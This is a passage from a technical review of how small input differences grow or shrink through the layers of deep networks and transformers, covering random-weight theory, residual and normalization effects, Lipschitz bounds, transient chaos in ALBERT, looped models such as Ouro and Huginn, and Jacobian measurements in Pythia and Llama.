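The forward pass loses information in both the ordered and chaotic phases. In the ordered phase, a handwritten 3 and 8 lead to almost the same final state, so the network cannot distinguish them. In the chaotic phase, two similar 3s lead to unrelated states, so what the network learns about one doesn't help it with the other. Schoenholz and colleagues describe this loss with a depth scale ξ, the number of layers over which the gap between two inputs' correlation and its final value shrinks by a factor of e. In the ordered phase, ξ = −1/ln χ, which is about 9 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 99 at χ = 0.99, and becomes infinite at χ = 1.

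They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks were trainable up to a depth of about 6ξ, where the information about the correlation has shrunk by a factor of about 400. They could not explain why the limit is about 6ξ, but it was much the same for both datasets and two training methods.

Another experiment separated the loss of information from the size of the gradients by using dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. Dropout makes two copies of the same input become less similar, since each copy loses different neurons, but the size of the gradients can still be stable. Even when dropout removed only 1 per cent of neurons, networks deeper than about 100 layers could not be trained, and ξ predicted this limit accurately. Training therefore required both stable gradients and layers that preserved how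 similar two inputs were.

*Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) compared networks along the boundary whose tanh neurons were saturated to different degrees, and concluded that being on the boundary is necessary but not sufficient for optimal training. Starting on the boundary matters most for plain networks like these. In transformers, residual connections and normalization make the growth of a small difference depend much less on the exact size of the weights.

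### How residual connections soften the transition

A residual connection adds a block's output to its input. If the block's weights are random, a difference in the input produces a difference in the output that is on average perpendicular to it, so their squared lengths add. A block that multiplies the squared length of a difference by χ on its own therefore multiplies it by 1 + χ in the residual stream. This alone would make differences grow faster, but the stream also gets longer, and the normalization step before each block counteracts the growth by dividing the block's input by the stream's size.

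Suppose the residual stream starts with a mean square of 1 per entry, and each block adds another 1. Before block k, the mean square is k, so normalization divides the squared length of the difference by k. If the block itself preserves this squared length (χ = 1), it adds 1/k of the squared difference already in the stream. The total growth over K blocks is

(1 + 1/1)(1 + 1/2)(1 + 1/3) … (1 + 1/K) = K + 1.

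Over the 56 blocks of a 28-layer transformer, the squared difference grows by a factor of 57, so the difference becomes about 7.5 times longer. The stream also becomes 7.5 times longer, so the difference hasn't grown relative to the stream. With χ = 2, the squared difference grows by a factor of (K + 1)(K + 2)/2, where K is the number of blocks. That is a factor of 1,653, and the relative difference becomes about 5 times longer. In a plain network with χ = 2, the squared difference would grow by a factor of 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, if it stayed small enough not to saturate. Growth in the transformer therefore follows a power of the depth rather than an exponential. Yang and Schoenholz derived this kind of slower growth for residual networks in 2017, as Jaca and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

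### Transformers with random weights

Attention complicates the theory because it lets tokens influence one another. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, treated the tokens of one input as particles that move through space from layer to layer. They assumed all the token vectors have the same length and every pair is separated by the same angle. The squared length q and the dot product p of any two tokens then describe the whole arrangement. In simulations, an arrangement that began as two separate groups became more even with depth, which supports the assumption.

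With random weights, attention mostly draws tokens together. If every token gives about equal weight to all the others, they all receive almost the same average. Very uneven attention weights counteract this, because each token then takes most of its input from a few others. The feed-forward block can push tokens apart if its weights are large enough. In one setting, all tokens collapsed onto a single line when the weight scale σ_w was below about 2, but at larger values they moved apart until the angles between them were equal, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron extended to more dimensions.

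Cowsik and colleagues describe the two tendencies with an angle exponent:

λ_a = ln[(1 − p′/q′) / (1 − p/q)],

where p′ and q′ are the values after one more layer and the tokens start out almost aligned. Here 1 − p/q is the cosine distance between two tokens, so the angle itself grows at half this rate. The tokens collapse when λ_a is negative and separate when it is positive. At exactly zero, they still approach one another, but only in proportion to one over the number of layers.

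The gradient exponent, λ_g, is the growth rate per layer of the sum of the squared entries of the whole network's Jacobian. It determines whether gradients vanish or explode. It is also more relevant to the model's sensitivity than the angle exponent, λ_a, because it gives the mean squared growth of a random change to the input, whereas λ_a compares two tokens within the same text.

The two exponents change sign together in plain networks, but in a random transformer λ_g becomes positive at smaller weights than λ_a. With weights between the two thresholds, the tokens become more alike while a small change to the input grows. This is possible because the Jacobian also includes changes that move all tokens in the same direction, which do not affect the angles between them.

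Cowsik and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers to classify food photographs into 101 categories, to test whether the exponents predict how well training works. They varied the weight scale and the strength of the blocks relative to the residual path. Errors were lowest when both exponents were near zero at the start of training. Models with only one exponent near zero sometimes did badly, and a fitted combination of the two predicted the final test loss closely. They call the two conditions together "necessary and sufficient", but they tested only one type of network on one image dataset, with tanh neurons and attention in both directions. For the one-directional attention used in language models, they calculated the exponents but did not train a model. Both exponents were generally higher, and the boundaries moved to smaller weights and weaker blocks.

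All of this theory describes untrained weights. A model that starts with both exponents at zero can have quite different exponents after training, because the cancellation of cross terms depends on the weights being independent. Poole and colleagues suggest using the random network as a baseline for comparing trained ones.

### Attention: routing and mixing

Jaca and colleagues derived the Jacobian of each part of a trained transformer and measured most of these Jacobians in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer reasoning model. They report qualitatively identical results for Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

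An attention head (one of several that work in parallel in each attention block) computes Y = AXW. The rows of X are the token vectors, A contains the attention weights, and W combines the head's value and output matrices. A small change δX affects the output in two ways:

δY = (δA)XW + A(δX)W.

In the first term, routing, the input change alters how strongly tokens attend to one another, so the head draws on a different mixture of tokens. In the second term, mixing, the head averages the changed vectors using the old attention weights.

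Suppose a token divides its attention equally between two others, and a disturbance creates a gap of 0.1 between their scores. The attention weights move from 0.5 each to about 0.525 and 0.475, so the output moves by about 0.025 times the distance between the two vectors that the head is averaging. That is 0.1 if the vectors are 4 units apart, and 10 if they are 400 units apart. Routing has little effect when one token already receives almost all the attention, because a small change in the scores then barely alters the weights. In the model that Jaca and colleagues measured, the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, was between 40 and 80 per cent of its maximum, so routing remained active.

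Jaca and colleagues attribute all state-dependent amplification to routing, arguing that averaging cannot make a change longer. This is true for each output token, apart from any stretching by W, but not for the whole sequence. If 1,000 tokens all attend only to the first one, a change in that token appears in all 1,000 outputs, and the total length of the change grows by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. Jaca and colleagues found that the spectral norm of the attention Jacobian exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Mixing alone could produce the same pattern, so determining how much of the growth comes from routing would require measuring the two terms separately.

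### The feed-forward block

In many recent models, the feed-forward block multiplies two signals together:

output = W_down[SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)].

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and SiLU is a smooth function that is near zero for large negative inputs and near its input for large positive ones. A change in x alters both signals, so the Jacobian has one term for each.

With a single number as input and all weights equal to 1, a gated block computes SiLU(x) × x, which has a slope of about 1.7 at x = 1 and 6.1 at x = 3. A gated block becomes more sensitive as its positive activations increase, whereas the slope of tanh never exceeds 1 and falls as the input grows. The gated block therefore lacks the saturation that stops growth in the random networks of Poole and colleagues, and something else has to keep the states within bounds.

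In the trained model, the spectral norm of the feed-forward Jacobian exceeded 1 in every layer, and the mean squared growth of a random change exceeded 1 in all but the first few. Both rose toward the final layers. Jaca and colleagues also estimated the mean squared growth using the assumptions of the random-network theory, including that cross terms cancel. The estimate was close to the exact value in most layers. The errors were largest in the second and third layers, where a few unusual tokens raised the average. This suggests that part of the random-network theory still holds after training, at least within a single block. The estimate requires the average size of the activations, so researchers have to run the model first.

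### Normalization and the residual path

RMSNorm, the normalization used in this model, divides a vector x by S, the square root of the mean of its squared entries. For x = (3, 4), S is √12.5, or about 3.54, and the normalized vector is about (0.85, 1.13). The effect of RMSNorm on a small change to x depends on the direction of that change.

- A change of (0.03, 0.04) makes x one per cent longer but leaves its direction the same. S also grows by one per cent, so the output does not change at all.
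- A change of (0.04, −0.03) has the same length, 0.05, but is perpendicular to x. To a very good approximation, the output changes by 0.05/3.54, or about 0.014.

RMSNorm thus removes the radial part of a change, which points along x, and divides the rest by S. Jaca and colleagues conclude that normalization counteracts the stretching by the other blocks, but it shrinks the rest only when S is above 1. If x were (0.3, 0.4), S would be 0.354, and the same perpendicular change would become almost three times longer. Most implementations also multiply each entry by a learned factor, which the derivation leaves out and which can enlarge a difference again.

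Removing the radial part of a random change usually has little effect, because in a vector with 1,536 entries that part accounts on average for 1/1,536 of the change's squared length. Removing it would matter much more if attention and feed-forward blocks stretched differences mainly along x. Jaca and colleagues describe the radial part as the most expansive, but their derivation does not establish this.

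The residual path carries the whole difference past the block, including the radial part. If the difference is v, and the block (together with the normalization before it) turns it into Jv, the difference after the addition is v + Jv. Its squared length is

‖v + Jv‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖Jv‖² + 2v·Jv.

The last term can be negative, so a block's effect depends on the direction of the change it produces as well as the size. Take a difference of length 1 and a block that turns it into a change of length 1.5. The new difference has length 2.5 if the change points the same way as the original difference, and about 1.8 if it is perpendicular. If the change points the opposite way, the length is only 0.5, so an expansive block has halved the difference. A contractive block that returns half of the difference in the same direction makes the difference 50 per cent longer.

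For this reason, spectral norms above 1 in the attention and feed-forward blocks show only that a layer could enlarge differences, not that it does. Normalization does not directly affect the residual stream, since it only limits what the next block adds. A difference in the stream shrinks in absolute terms only if a block's output partly cancels it. The norms of successive blocks, like those of successive layers, cannot simply be multiplied.

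### Worst-case bounds

Another approach is to look for a limit on growth that holds for every input, rather than measure typical growth. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if it never enlarges the distance between any two inputs by more than a factor of L.

Jaca and colleagues report that Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih showed in 2021 that self-attention has no upper limit on how much it can enlarge a small change if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Three one-number tokens, R, −R and 0, show why. Let each attention score be the product of two tokens, and consider the output for the last one. Its scores are all 0, so it gives each token a weight of 1/3. If the last token changes by a tiny amount v, its scores for the other two become vR and −vR, which moves attention from one to the other. The output then changes by about (2R² + 1)v/3. The growth factor is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R =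 100, and it increases without limit as R grows.

If a model normalizes the inputs to attention, R is limited, so the attention block has a finite bound that depends on the weights. Normalization has the opposite problem, because its growth factor 1/S becomes very large when the state is close to zero. Implementations usually prevent this by adding a small constant to the denominator.

Jaca and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Nair that the softmax function on its own has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. With two tokens that receive weights a and 1 − a, the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian is 2a(1 − a), which reaches 1/2 when the weights are equal. But if 1,000 tokens share the attention equally, the norm is 1/1,000, which is 500 times smaller than the bound. So even a bound that is exact for the worst input can greatly overstate the sensitivity for a typical one.

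Multiplying the bounds of many blocks gives a much looser bound. If a block, including its normalization, has Lipschitz constant c, the block and its residual path together have a constant of at most 1 + c. With c = 1, the bound for 56 blocks is 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. In the random network described earlier, 56 blocks that each preserve the length of an average difference made it only about 7.5 times longer. The growth would come near the bound only if every block pushed the same difference further in the same direction.

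Engineers could guarantee a low bound by restricting the weights throughout training. To keep the total at or below 10 over 56 blocks, c could be no more than about 0.042, so each block could add at most 4.2 per cent to any difference in the stream. The low bound would guarantee that some small input changes could not alter the model's choice of words. If the embeddings change by a vector of length r, and L is the Lipschitz constant from embeddings to logits, the gap between two logits can change by at most √2·Lr. With L = 10 and r = 4 × 10⁻⁴, about the size that Jaca and colleagues used, greedy decoding would choose the same next token whenever the leading logit was more than 0.006 ahead. With L = 7 × 10¹⁶, the lead would have to be about 4 × 10¹³, far more than any model produces.

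Bounding the Lipschitz constant could hurt performance, because the model might need large growth factors to do its task. A bound of 10 prevents it from turning a difference of 0.01 between two embeddings into a difference of more than 0.1 between their logits, even if the two words require opposite continuations. Training could avoid part of this restriction by moving the embeddings further apart. If all embeddings become 100 times longer and the first layer divides by 100, the model computes the same function of the text, but its Lipschitz constant is 100 times lower. A low constant is therefore evidence of robustness only relative to the distances between embeddings and the size of the disturbances the model is likely to meet.

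## Do models that repeat the same layers become chaotic?

If a model repeats a single layer, researchers can run it well past its normal depth to test for long-run chaos. The claim that language models show transient chaos comes from such an experiment on ALBERT. Researchers have since measured larger models that repeat a block of layers, and these behave differently from ALBERT and from one another.

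### Transient chaos in ALBERT

ALBERT is a compact version of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. It reads a whole text at once and does not generate one token after another. ALBERT-large represents each token by 1,024 numbers and applies its single layer 24 times. The text enters only once, when its embeddings set the initial state x(0). After that, the layer acts on the state alone:

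x(t+1) = f[x(t)].

Unlike most current models, ALBERT normalizes each token's vector after adding a block's output to it, so the vectors stay bounded no matter how many times the model repeats its layers.

Inoue and colleagues fed 1,000 Wikipedia sentences of 32 tokens each to the trained model and to five copies with random weights. They ran the models for up to a million steps, about 42,000 times the trained depth. In one run of 600,000 steps, the state wandered irregularly and then abruptly settled into a repeating cycle. The local exponent was positive before the change and negative after it. The negative value means this cycle attracts neighbouring states, which a cycle caused only by the computer's limited precision would not do.

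*Transient chaos in bidirectional encoder representations from transformers* (*Physical Review Research*, 2022) concludes that the trained model is not chaotic in the long run, because all its observed runs ended in the same cycle. All 1,000 sentences first produced a chaotic stretch in the trained model. In the random networks, 38.5 per cent of the sentences produced no chaotic stretch, and the stretches that did occur were generally shorter.

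### How strong the chaos is

The average local exponent during chaotic stretches was 0.0954 in the trained model and 0.00641 in the random networks. The 2021 version of the paper is ambiguous about the unit. Its printed algorithm records growth over 50 steps without dividing by 50, but a figure caption equates the exponent with the slope of the growing distance, which would make it a rate per step. The two readings give very different amounts of growth over ALBERT's 24 layers:

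| | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a chaotic stretch | 61.5% | 100% |
| Average exponent in chaotic stretches | 0.00641 | 0.0954 |
| Growth over 24 layers, if the exponent is per step | 1.17-fold | 9.9-fold |
| Growth over 24 layers, if it is per 50 steps | 1.003-fold | 1.05-fold |

The exponent is positive either way, but only the first reading would make the trained model noticeably sensitive at its normal depth.

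Even the first reading probably overstates the growth in those 24 layers, because the average comes from much longer runs. For Wikipedia sentences, the trained model's local exponent was relatively small during the first 100 steps. By contrast, Inoue and colleagues found that chaos was more likely in the early steps for sentence pairs from STS-B, a benchmark in which a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The small early exponent may therefore be specific to text like ALBERT's training data.

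The perturbations were also fairly large. The researchers reset the difference between the two copies to a length of 1 at the start of each round, whereas Jones used a millionth of that in the soft-token map. If the entries of ALBERT's state are of order one, a state of 32 × 1,024 numbers has a length of about 181, and two unrelated states are about 256 apart. At the reported exponent of 0.0954 per step, a difference of length 1 would grow to about 118 in 50 steps. That is close enough to 256 to slow the growth, so the exponent for very small differences could be higher. Repeating the measurement with a smaller perturbation would test this.

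The comparison with random networks also has a weakness, because the random weights may have been smaller than the trained ones. The random weights had a standard deviation of at most 0.02, which for 1,024 inputs corresponds to a σ_w² of no more than 0.41. In the plain tanh networks of Poole and colleagues, χ cannot exceed σ_w², so a network with such small weights would be well inside the ordered phase. ALBERT's normalization and residual connections change the threshold, but if training enlarged the weights, that alone could still have raised the exponent. Random weights of the same size as the trained ones would be a better control.

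### Why the token vectors become identical

In every case that Inoue and colleagues examined, the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence eventually became the same. They call this token-vector synchronization and measure it by the average squared distance of the token vectors from their mean,

D(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(t) − x̄(t)‖²,

where N is the number of tokens and x̄ is their mean. They counted the tokens as synchronized once D fell below 10⁻⁵. The trained model took much longer to reach this point than the random networks, whatever the number of tokens.

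A simplified calculation shows how attention can cause this. Each token's vector can be written as m + dᵢ, where m is the part that all tokens share and the dᵢ average to zero. If every token attends equally to all the others and the head's matrices leave vectors unchanged, each token receives m. The residual connection adds this to the token's own vector, giving 2m + dᵢ. Normalization then roughly halves the result, giving m + dᵢ/2. The shared part keeps its length while the individual part halves, so D falls by a factor of four. Starting from 1, D would drop below 10⁻⁵ in nine steps. In a real model, uneven attention and the feed-forward block slow this process.

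Once the vectors are identical, attention can no longer route information. Averaging 32 copies of a vector returns the same vector whatever the weights are, so a small change in the weights has no effect. Attention becomes a fixed linear map, leaving the feed-forward block and normalization as the only nonlinear parts.

For most of a run of hundreds of thousands of steps, every token has the same state. For the Wikipedia sentences, the number of directions over which the sentences' states were spread fell sharply between steps 50 and 150, which Inoue and colleagues attribute to synchronization. Any chaos after synchronization is in a single vector of 1,024 numbers, repeated for every token. We can learn little from it about how ALBERT processes a sentence, because the state no longer distinguishes one word from another.

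*Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, found the same tendency in BERT, ALBERT and four sizes of GPT-2. In every model and for every prompt, the token vectors formed clusters and occupied fewer and fewer dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that such clusters form when all the attention matrices are identity matrices. The post also reports that learned weights slow the collapse compared with random ones, which agrees with the delayed synchronization in trained ALBERT. GPT-2 has at most 48 layers, far short of the depths reached in the longest ALBERT runs.

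### Whether chaos helps the model

Inoue and colleagues argue that chaos is useful to ALBERT. They reason that differences between sentences would disappear if the state converged to one fixed point or cycle, whereas a chaotic model magnifies and retains them. Their evidence is that the trained model performs better on language tasks than the random networks and stays chaotic for longer. But training changes many properties at once, so the comparison doesn't show that either of these differences caused the other.

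Their measurements of performance at different depths count against a simple version of the argument. ALBERT's accuracy at filling in masked words stayed fairly high across a broad range of depths around step 24. On STS-B, performance peaked at step 16 and then declined, although the model can remain chaotic for far longer. When the researchers also trained the layer itself on STS-B, the scores stayed level up to about step 60. The model is therefore most useful early on, before its tokens synchronize. A fully synchronized state could not correctly fill in several different missing words, because it would give the same prediction at every position.

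Chaos would also separate two sentences with the same meaning, a drawback that Schoenholz and colleagues described in random networks. A direct test would be to train several versions of ALBERT with different exponents but otherwise similar properties and compare their performance.

### Giving the model its input again

A model can also retain its input without chaos if it receives the text again at each repeat. This is called input injection. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses what happens without it. Suppose the state approaches a fixed point and every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has a size below 1. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which the Jacobian multiplies a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged, up to sign.) The effect of the initial state on the state after T repeats then shrinks exponentially:

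‖dx(T)/dx(0)‖ ≤ C·α^T, with α below 1.

If the text enters only through the initial state, its influence gradually fades as the layers repeat. For example, repeating x → 0.5x brings every starting value toward 0. Injecting the text at every repetition changes the map to x → 0.5x + c, where c represents the text. The state then converges to 2c, which depends on the text but not on the starting value.

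A model without injection can retain information about its input by having many fixed points. For example, the map (x, y) → (0.5x, y) halves x at each step and leaves y unchanged, so it converges but retains y forever. Its largest Lyapunov exponent is zero, so it is not chaotic. A model like ALBERT could therefore retain information about its input without being chaotic, but ALBERT's runs all ended in the same cycle, so they did not preserve their inputs in this way.

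A model with injection can have a negative exponent and still be sensitive to changes in its text. In the map x → ax + c, with a between 0 and 1, each repeat multiplies a disturbance of the state by a, which shrinks it, but a change in c moves the fixed point by 1/(1 − a) times as much. That is twice the change for a = 0.5 and 100 times the change for a = 0.99, although the exponent is negative in both cases. The exponent describes only the effect of a one-time disturbance, whereas a changed word alters the input at every repeat.

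### Recurrent self-attention

Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied a small model with injection. It repeats an attention block without a feed-forward block:

X(t+1) = RMSNorm[X(t) + η(C + attention(X(t)))],

where C is the input and η is a step size. They trained it for 16 repeats, mainly on Sudoku puzzles. In the models that solved the puzzles well, the largest Lyapunov exponent was slightly positive, about 0.1, and two nearby starting states separated. An exponent of 0.1 corresponds to roughly fivefold growth over 16 repeats. The researchers report similar exponents on an image-classification dataset and a language-modelling task.

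They attribute exponents near zero largely to normalization, as an example with rotations illustrates. Suppose each step takes a vector and adds another of the same length at right angles to it. The vector (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), which is √2 times as long. Without normalization, both the vector and any small difference between two vectors would grow by this factor at every step, or 256-fold over 16 steps. The exponent would be 0.35. Normalization divides by √2 each time, leaving a 45-degree rotation, which preserves the distance between neighbouring states on the circle and has an exponent of zero.

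Tomihari and Karakida found high accuracy only in models with normalization, whose exponents clustered near zero. They also tested attention with symmetric weights. Under suitable conditions, such models have an energy, a quantity that falls until the state stops moving, so they cannot follow a cycle or a chaotic path. The symmetric models had negative exponents and lower accuracy. However, training was unstable for these models and those without normalization, so the researchers trained them for only one pass through the data, compared with 100 for the standard model. Their lower accuracy could therefore be due to the shorter training.

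Two further experiments give better evidence that strong convergence is unnecessary. A training penalty that favored symmetric weights made the model's dynamics more convergent but reduced its accuracy. Another penalty, which pushed the largest singular value of each weight matrix toward 1, improved accuracy. The standard model's accuracy on the Sudoku puzzles also kept rising when it ran for more than 16 repeats, so mild sensitivity in its hidden states did not prevent it from finding the right answers.

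The exponents come from only 16 steps on one randomly selected example, so they are finite-time exponents and may reflect only a short transient. The model was also much simpler than a working language model, with no feed-forward block, no positional encoding (information about each token's position), and no masking (the rule that tokens may attend only to earlier ones).

### Ouro and Huginn

Ouro and Huginn are complete language models that repeat a block of many layers before producing each token. Ouro, from ByteDance, was trained with four repeats, or loops, and receives the text only at the start of the first loop. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, runs for up to 32 loops and feeds the encoded input into every loop through an extra component called an adapter.

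*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* compared Huginn and Ouro by measuring Lyapunov exponents in many directions at once. Huginn converged in every measured direction. The smaller Ouro model, with 1.4 billion parameters, was mildly chaotic, and its finite-time exponents ruled out convergence over the measured loops. The study also measured Huginn's largest exponent at eight points during training and found that convergence appeared early and persisted.

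In both models, large expansions and contractions in different parts of a loop nearly cancel. The exponents of the parts add up, so contributions of +2.0 and −2.1 give a total of −0.1. Changing either contribution by about 10 per cent could then make the total positive. In Huginn, almost all of the cancellation is between the adapter and the first block of the loop. According to the study, injection leads to convergence only if these two parts balance in the right way.

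Ouro's expansion and contraction are spread over 25 sublayers. Its late layers affect some directions much more than others, while RMSNorm rescales nearly all directions equally. This combination gives Ouro a wide range of exponents. For example, if a layer scales differences in three directions by 3, 1 and 0.5, and normalization then halves all three, the net factors are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25. A difference then grows in the first direction and shrinks in the other two.

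An exponent measured over a few loops describes Ouro while it works properly, but cannot establish chaos in the long-run sense. That would require running the model well past four loops, where it stops working properly. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a set of measurements on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tested the 1.4-billion-parameter model with up to 20 loops. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at four loops and was close to zero at 20, by which point the model mostly repeated itself.

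Failure to settle is also not typical of all Ouro models. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) measured on three sets of prompts how often the loops settled while the models generated text:

| Model | Share that settled |
|---|---|
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | 10–19% |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion, reasoning version | 40–62% |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion | 93–96% |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion, reasoning version | 86–92% |
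| Huginn | 98–99% |

The larger Ouro models settled almost as often as Huginn, although they have the same basic design as the smaller ones. Whether a model settles therefore depends on its size and training as well as on input injection.

Settling is weaker evidence against chaos than a negative Lyapunov exponent. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) found that the keys and values, the vectors from which attention computes its scores and outputs, changed less with each loop in both Ouro and Huginn, and interprets this as convergence to a fixed point. But the state can take ever smaller steps while a small disturbance grows. Consider the map (x, y) → (0.5x, 1.2y), starting from (1, 0). The state approaches (0, 0) in steps that halve each time. A disturbance of 0.001 in the second coordinate grows by 20 per cent per loop and reaches about 1.5 after 40 loops. After four loops it is still only 0.002,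 so measuring the size of the steps over four loops would not reveal the growth.

Ouro's predictions also settle earlier than its positive exponent might suggest. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the most likely next token after the third loop was already the final one in 92 per cent of cases. The study also traced intermediate results, such as the name of a country that a question implies but doesn't mention. In Ouro, such a result disappears at the boundary between two loops, and the next loop computes it again. Huginn computes it by the second or third loop, and it remains readable through all 16 loops in the test. The injected input sustains it, rather than the state carried over from the previous loop.

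Convergence protects Huginn against very small disturbances, but not necessarily against larger ones. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) measured how much the errors from storing keys and values with few bits changed the model's next-token probabilities, and compared the result with a prediction from derivatives. The two agreed to within about 16 per cent when the error was confined to any one of the last eight of 32 loops. When the error was confined to the eighth loop, the actual change was about 870 times the predicted change (1.83 against 0.0021 on the study's scale).

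## Does a small difference grow through the layers of an ordinary model?

An ordinary model stops at its last layer, so researchers cannot run the long-run test that Inoue and colleagues ran on ALBERT. They can only measure how much a difference has grown by each layer. In the trained models they have examined, it grows much less than the norms of the separate layers would allow.

### Early growth and a level middle

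Jaca and colleagues passed a set of slightly altered copies of one token's embedding through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and measured the size of the disturbance at each of the model's 28 layers. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level in the middle layers, and shrank in the last few. They report the same behaviour in Phi-4-mini-instruct.

They suggest that the model mixes information from the context as widely as possible in the middle layers, and that the late decrease comes from the model settling on one next token. The measurement doesn't test either explanation, but it shows that the middle layers hardly enlarge a typical disturbance, even though their attention and feed-forward blocks have spectral norms above 1. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent taken over the middle layers alone would be close to zero.

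The disturbance may even shrink there relative to the residual stream. In a larger Qwen model, discussed below, the hidden states grow about 8 per cent longer at each layer through most of the network. If the same were true of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the stream would become 4.7 times longer over 20 layers, and a disturbance of constant size would become 4.7 times smaller relative to it. The disturbance's effect on the next block depends on this relative size, because normalization divides the block's input by the stream's size.

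### A nearly linear response

The disturbance in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, with a fitted power of 0.993 ± 0.007. Over a tenfold range of sizes, this differs from exact proportionality by less than 2 per cent. For disturbances this small, the layers therefore act almost like a fixed matrix, the product of their Jacobians. If such disturbances often pushed part of the network across a sharp threshold, the response would jump instead of growing in proportion.

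The measured response did not fall below about 5 × 10⁻⁴, however small the initial disturbance. Most activations in the model lie between 0.5 and 1, where neighboring 16-bit numbers are about that far apart.

A linear response shows that growth doesn't depend on the size of the disturbance, but not whether the system is chaotic. Starting from 0.2, the chaotic map x → 4x(1 − x) enlarges differences of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ by the same factor, about 39, in five steps. The map x → 1.1x, which is not chaotic, enlarges both by a factor of 1.6 in the same number of steps. A Lyapunov exponent depends on the growth factor, which is close to 1 per layer in the middle layers.

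### How training changes the layers

Farid measured the growth in the worst direction at different stages of training. He used eleven public checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and six of Pythia-160M, which has 12. They run from the random initial weights to the end of training at step 143,000. For each layer he calculated the relative exponent

Λ̃(ℓ) = ln σ(ℓ) − ln(‖x(ℓ+1)‖ / ‖x(ℓ)‖),

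where σ(ℓ) is the spectral norm of the layer's Jacobian, including the residual path, and x(ℓ) is the residual stream of all 16 tokens. If a layer can triple a difference while the stream becomes 1.5 times longer, the relative exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Before training, the exponent fell with depth. The first layer of Pythia-70M had an exponent of 1.20 and the last layer 0.53, while the corresponding values for Pythia-160M were 1.19 and 0.39. Training eventually raised it in every layer, but not steadily. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, it had dropped from 0.53 to 0.22 at step 128. By the end of training, the average layer could enlarge a difference about tenfold relative to the stream in Pythia-70M and about ninefold in Pythia-160M, up from about twofold in both. The average was still rising at the last checkpoint.

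The exponent for the whole stack of layers changed much less. In Pythia-70M, it settled between 1.11 and 1.18 by step 4,000, less than 3 per cent of the way through training.

| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent of a layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
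| Ratio of stack growth to the product of layer norms, in logarithms | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Total growth in the worst direction | about 190-fold | about 800-fold | about 220-fold | about 1,100-fold |
| The same, relative to the stream | about 7-fold | about 8-fold | about 8-fold | about 4-fold |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. The exponent for the whole stack does not subtract the growth of the stream, but we can do so using Farid's other figures. In trained Pythia-70M, the logarithm of the difference's total growth is 6 × 1.11, or 6.7, which means the difference grows about 800-fold. Dividing 6.7 by 0.36 gives 18.5 for the summed logarithms of the layer norms. The summed relative exponents are 6 × 2.32, or 13.9, so the remaining 4.6 is the logarithm of the stream's own growth, which is about 100-fold. Relative to the stream, the difference therefore grows only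 about eightfold.

By this calculation, training made each layer much more sensitive but left the relative sensitivity of the whole network roughly unchanged. The figure for trained Pythia-160M is the least certain, because rounding in the published ratio alone means it could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 7.9. A few tokens with very long vectors could also account for most of the length of the stream. A difference in the other tokens would then be proportionally larger than the table shows.

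Farid explains the falling ratio by saying that the most-stretched directions of successive layers become less aligned. The ratio could also fall without any change in alignment if the layers stretch some directions much more than others. If every layer doubled all directions equally, any difference would grow by each layer's full norm, and the ratio would be 1. When a layer stretches a few directions far more than the rest, a difference grows by the full norm only if it points along those directions.

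### A few directions dominate

A direct measurement of alignment supports the second explanation. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated Jacobians for every layer of three much larger models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B). They compared the 64 output directions that one layer stretches most with the 64 input directions that the next layer stretches most. The overlap would be 1 for identical sets and about 0.016 for random ones. It was 0.016 in untrained OLMo, 0.032 in trained OLMo and 0.016 in trained Llama. Successive layers were almost unaligned before training, and training slightly increased the alignment in OLMo.

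Training did change how unequally the stack treats different directions. Fernando and Guitchounts measured this with the effective rank. If σᵢ are the singular values of a matrix and pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ², then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank of a matrix equals the number of dimensions if the matrix stretches all directions equally, and 1 if it passes on only one. It was about 436 out of a possible 4,096 for Llama's last layer, and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Gemma's 42 layers had an effective rank of 5.9. OLMo's effective rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it.

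Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's input directions survive to the end. This is too strong, because a low effective rank means that growth is concentrated in a few directions, and the others need not shrink. For example, a matrix with 100 dimensions that stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the other 99 unchanged has an effective rank of about 20, although no direction shrinks. The finding does imply that the final effect of a disturbance depends heavily on its direction, so one along a dominant direction may matter far more than another of the same length.

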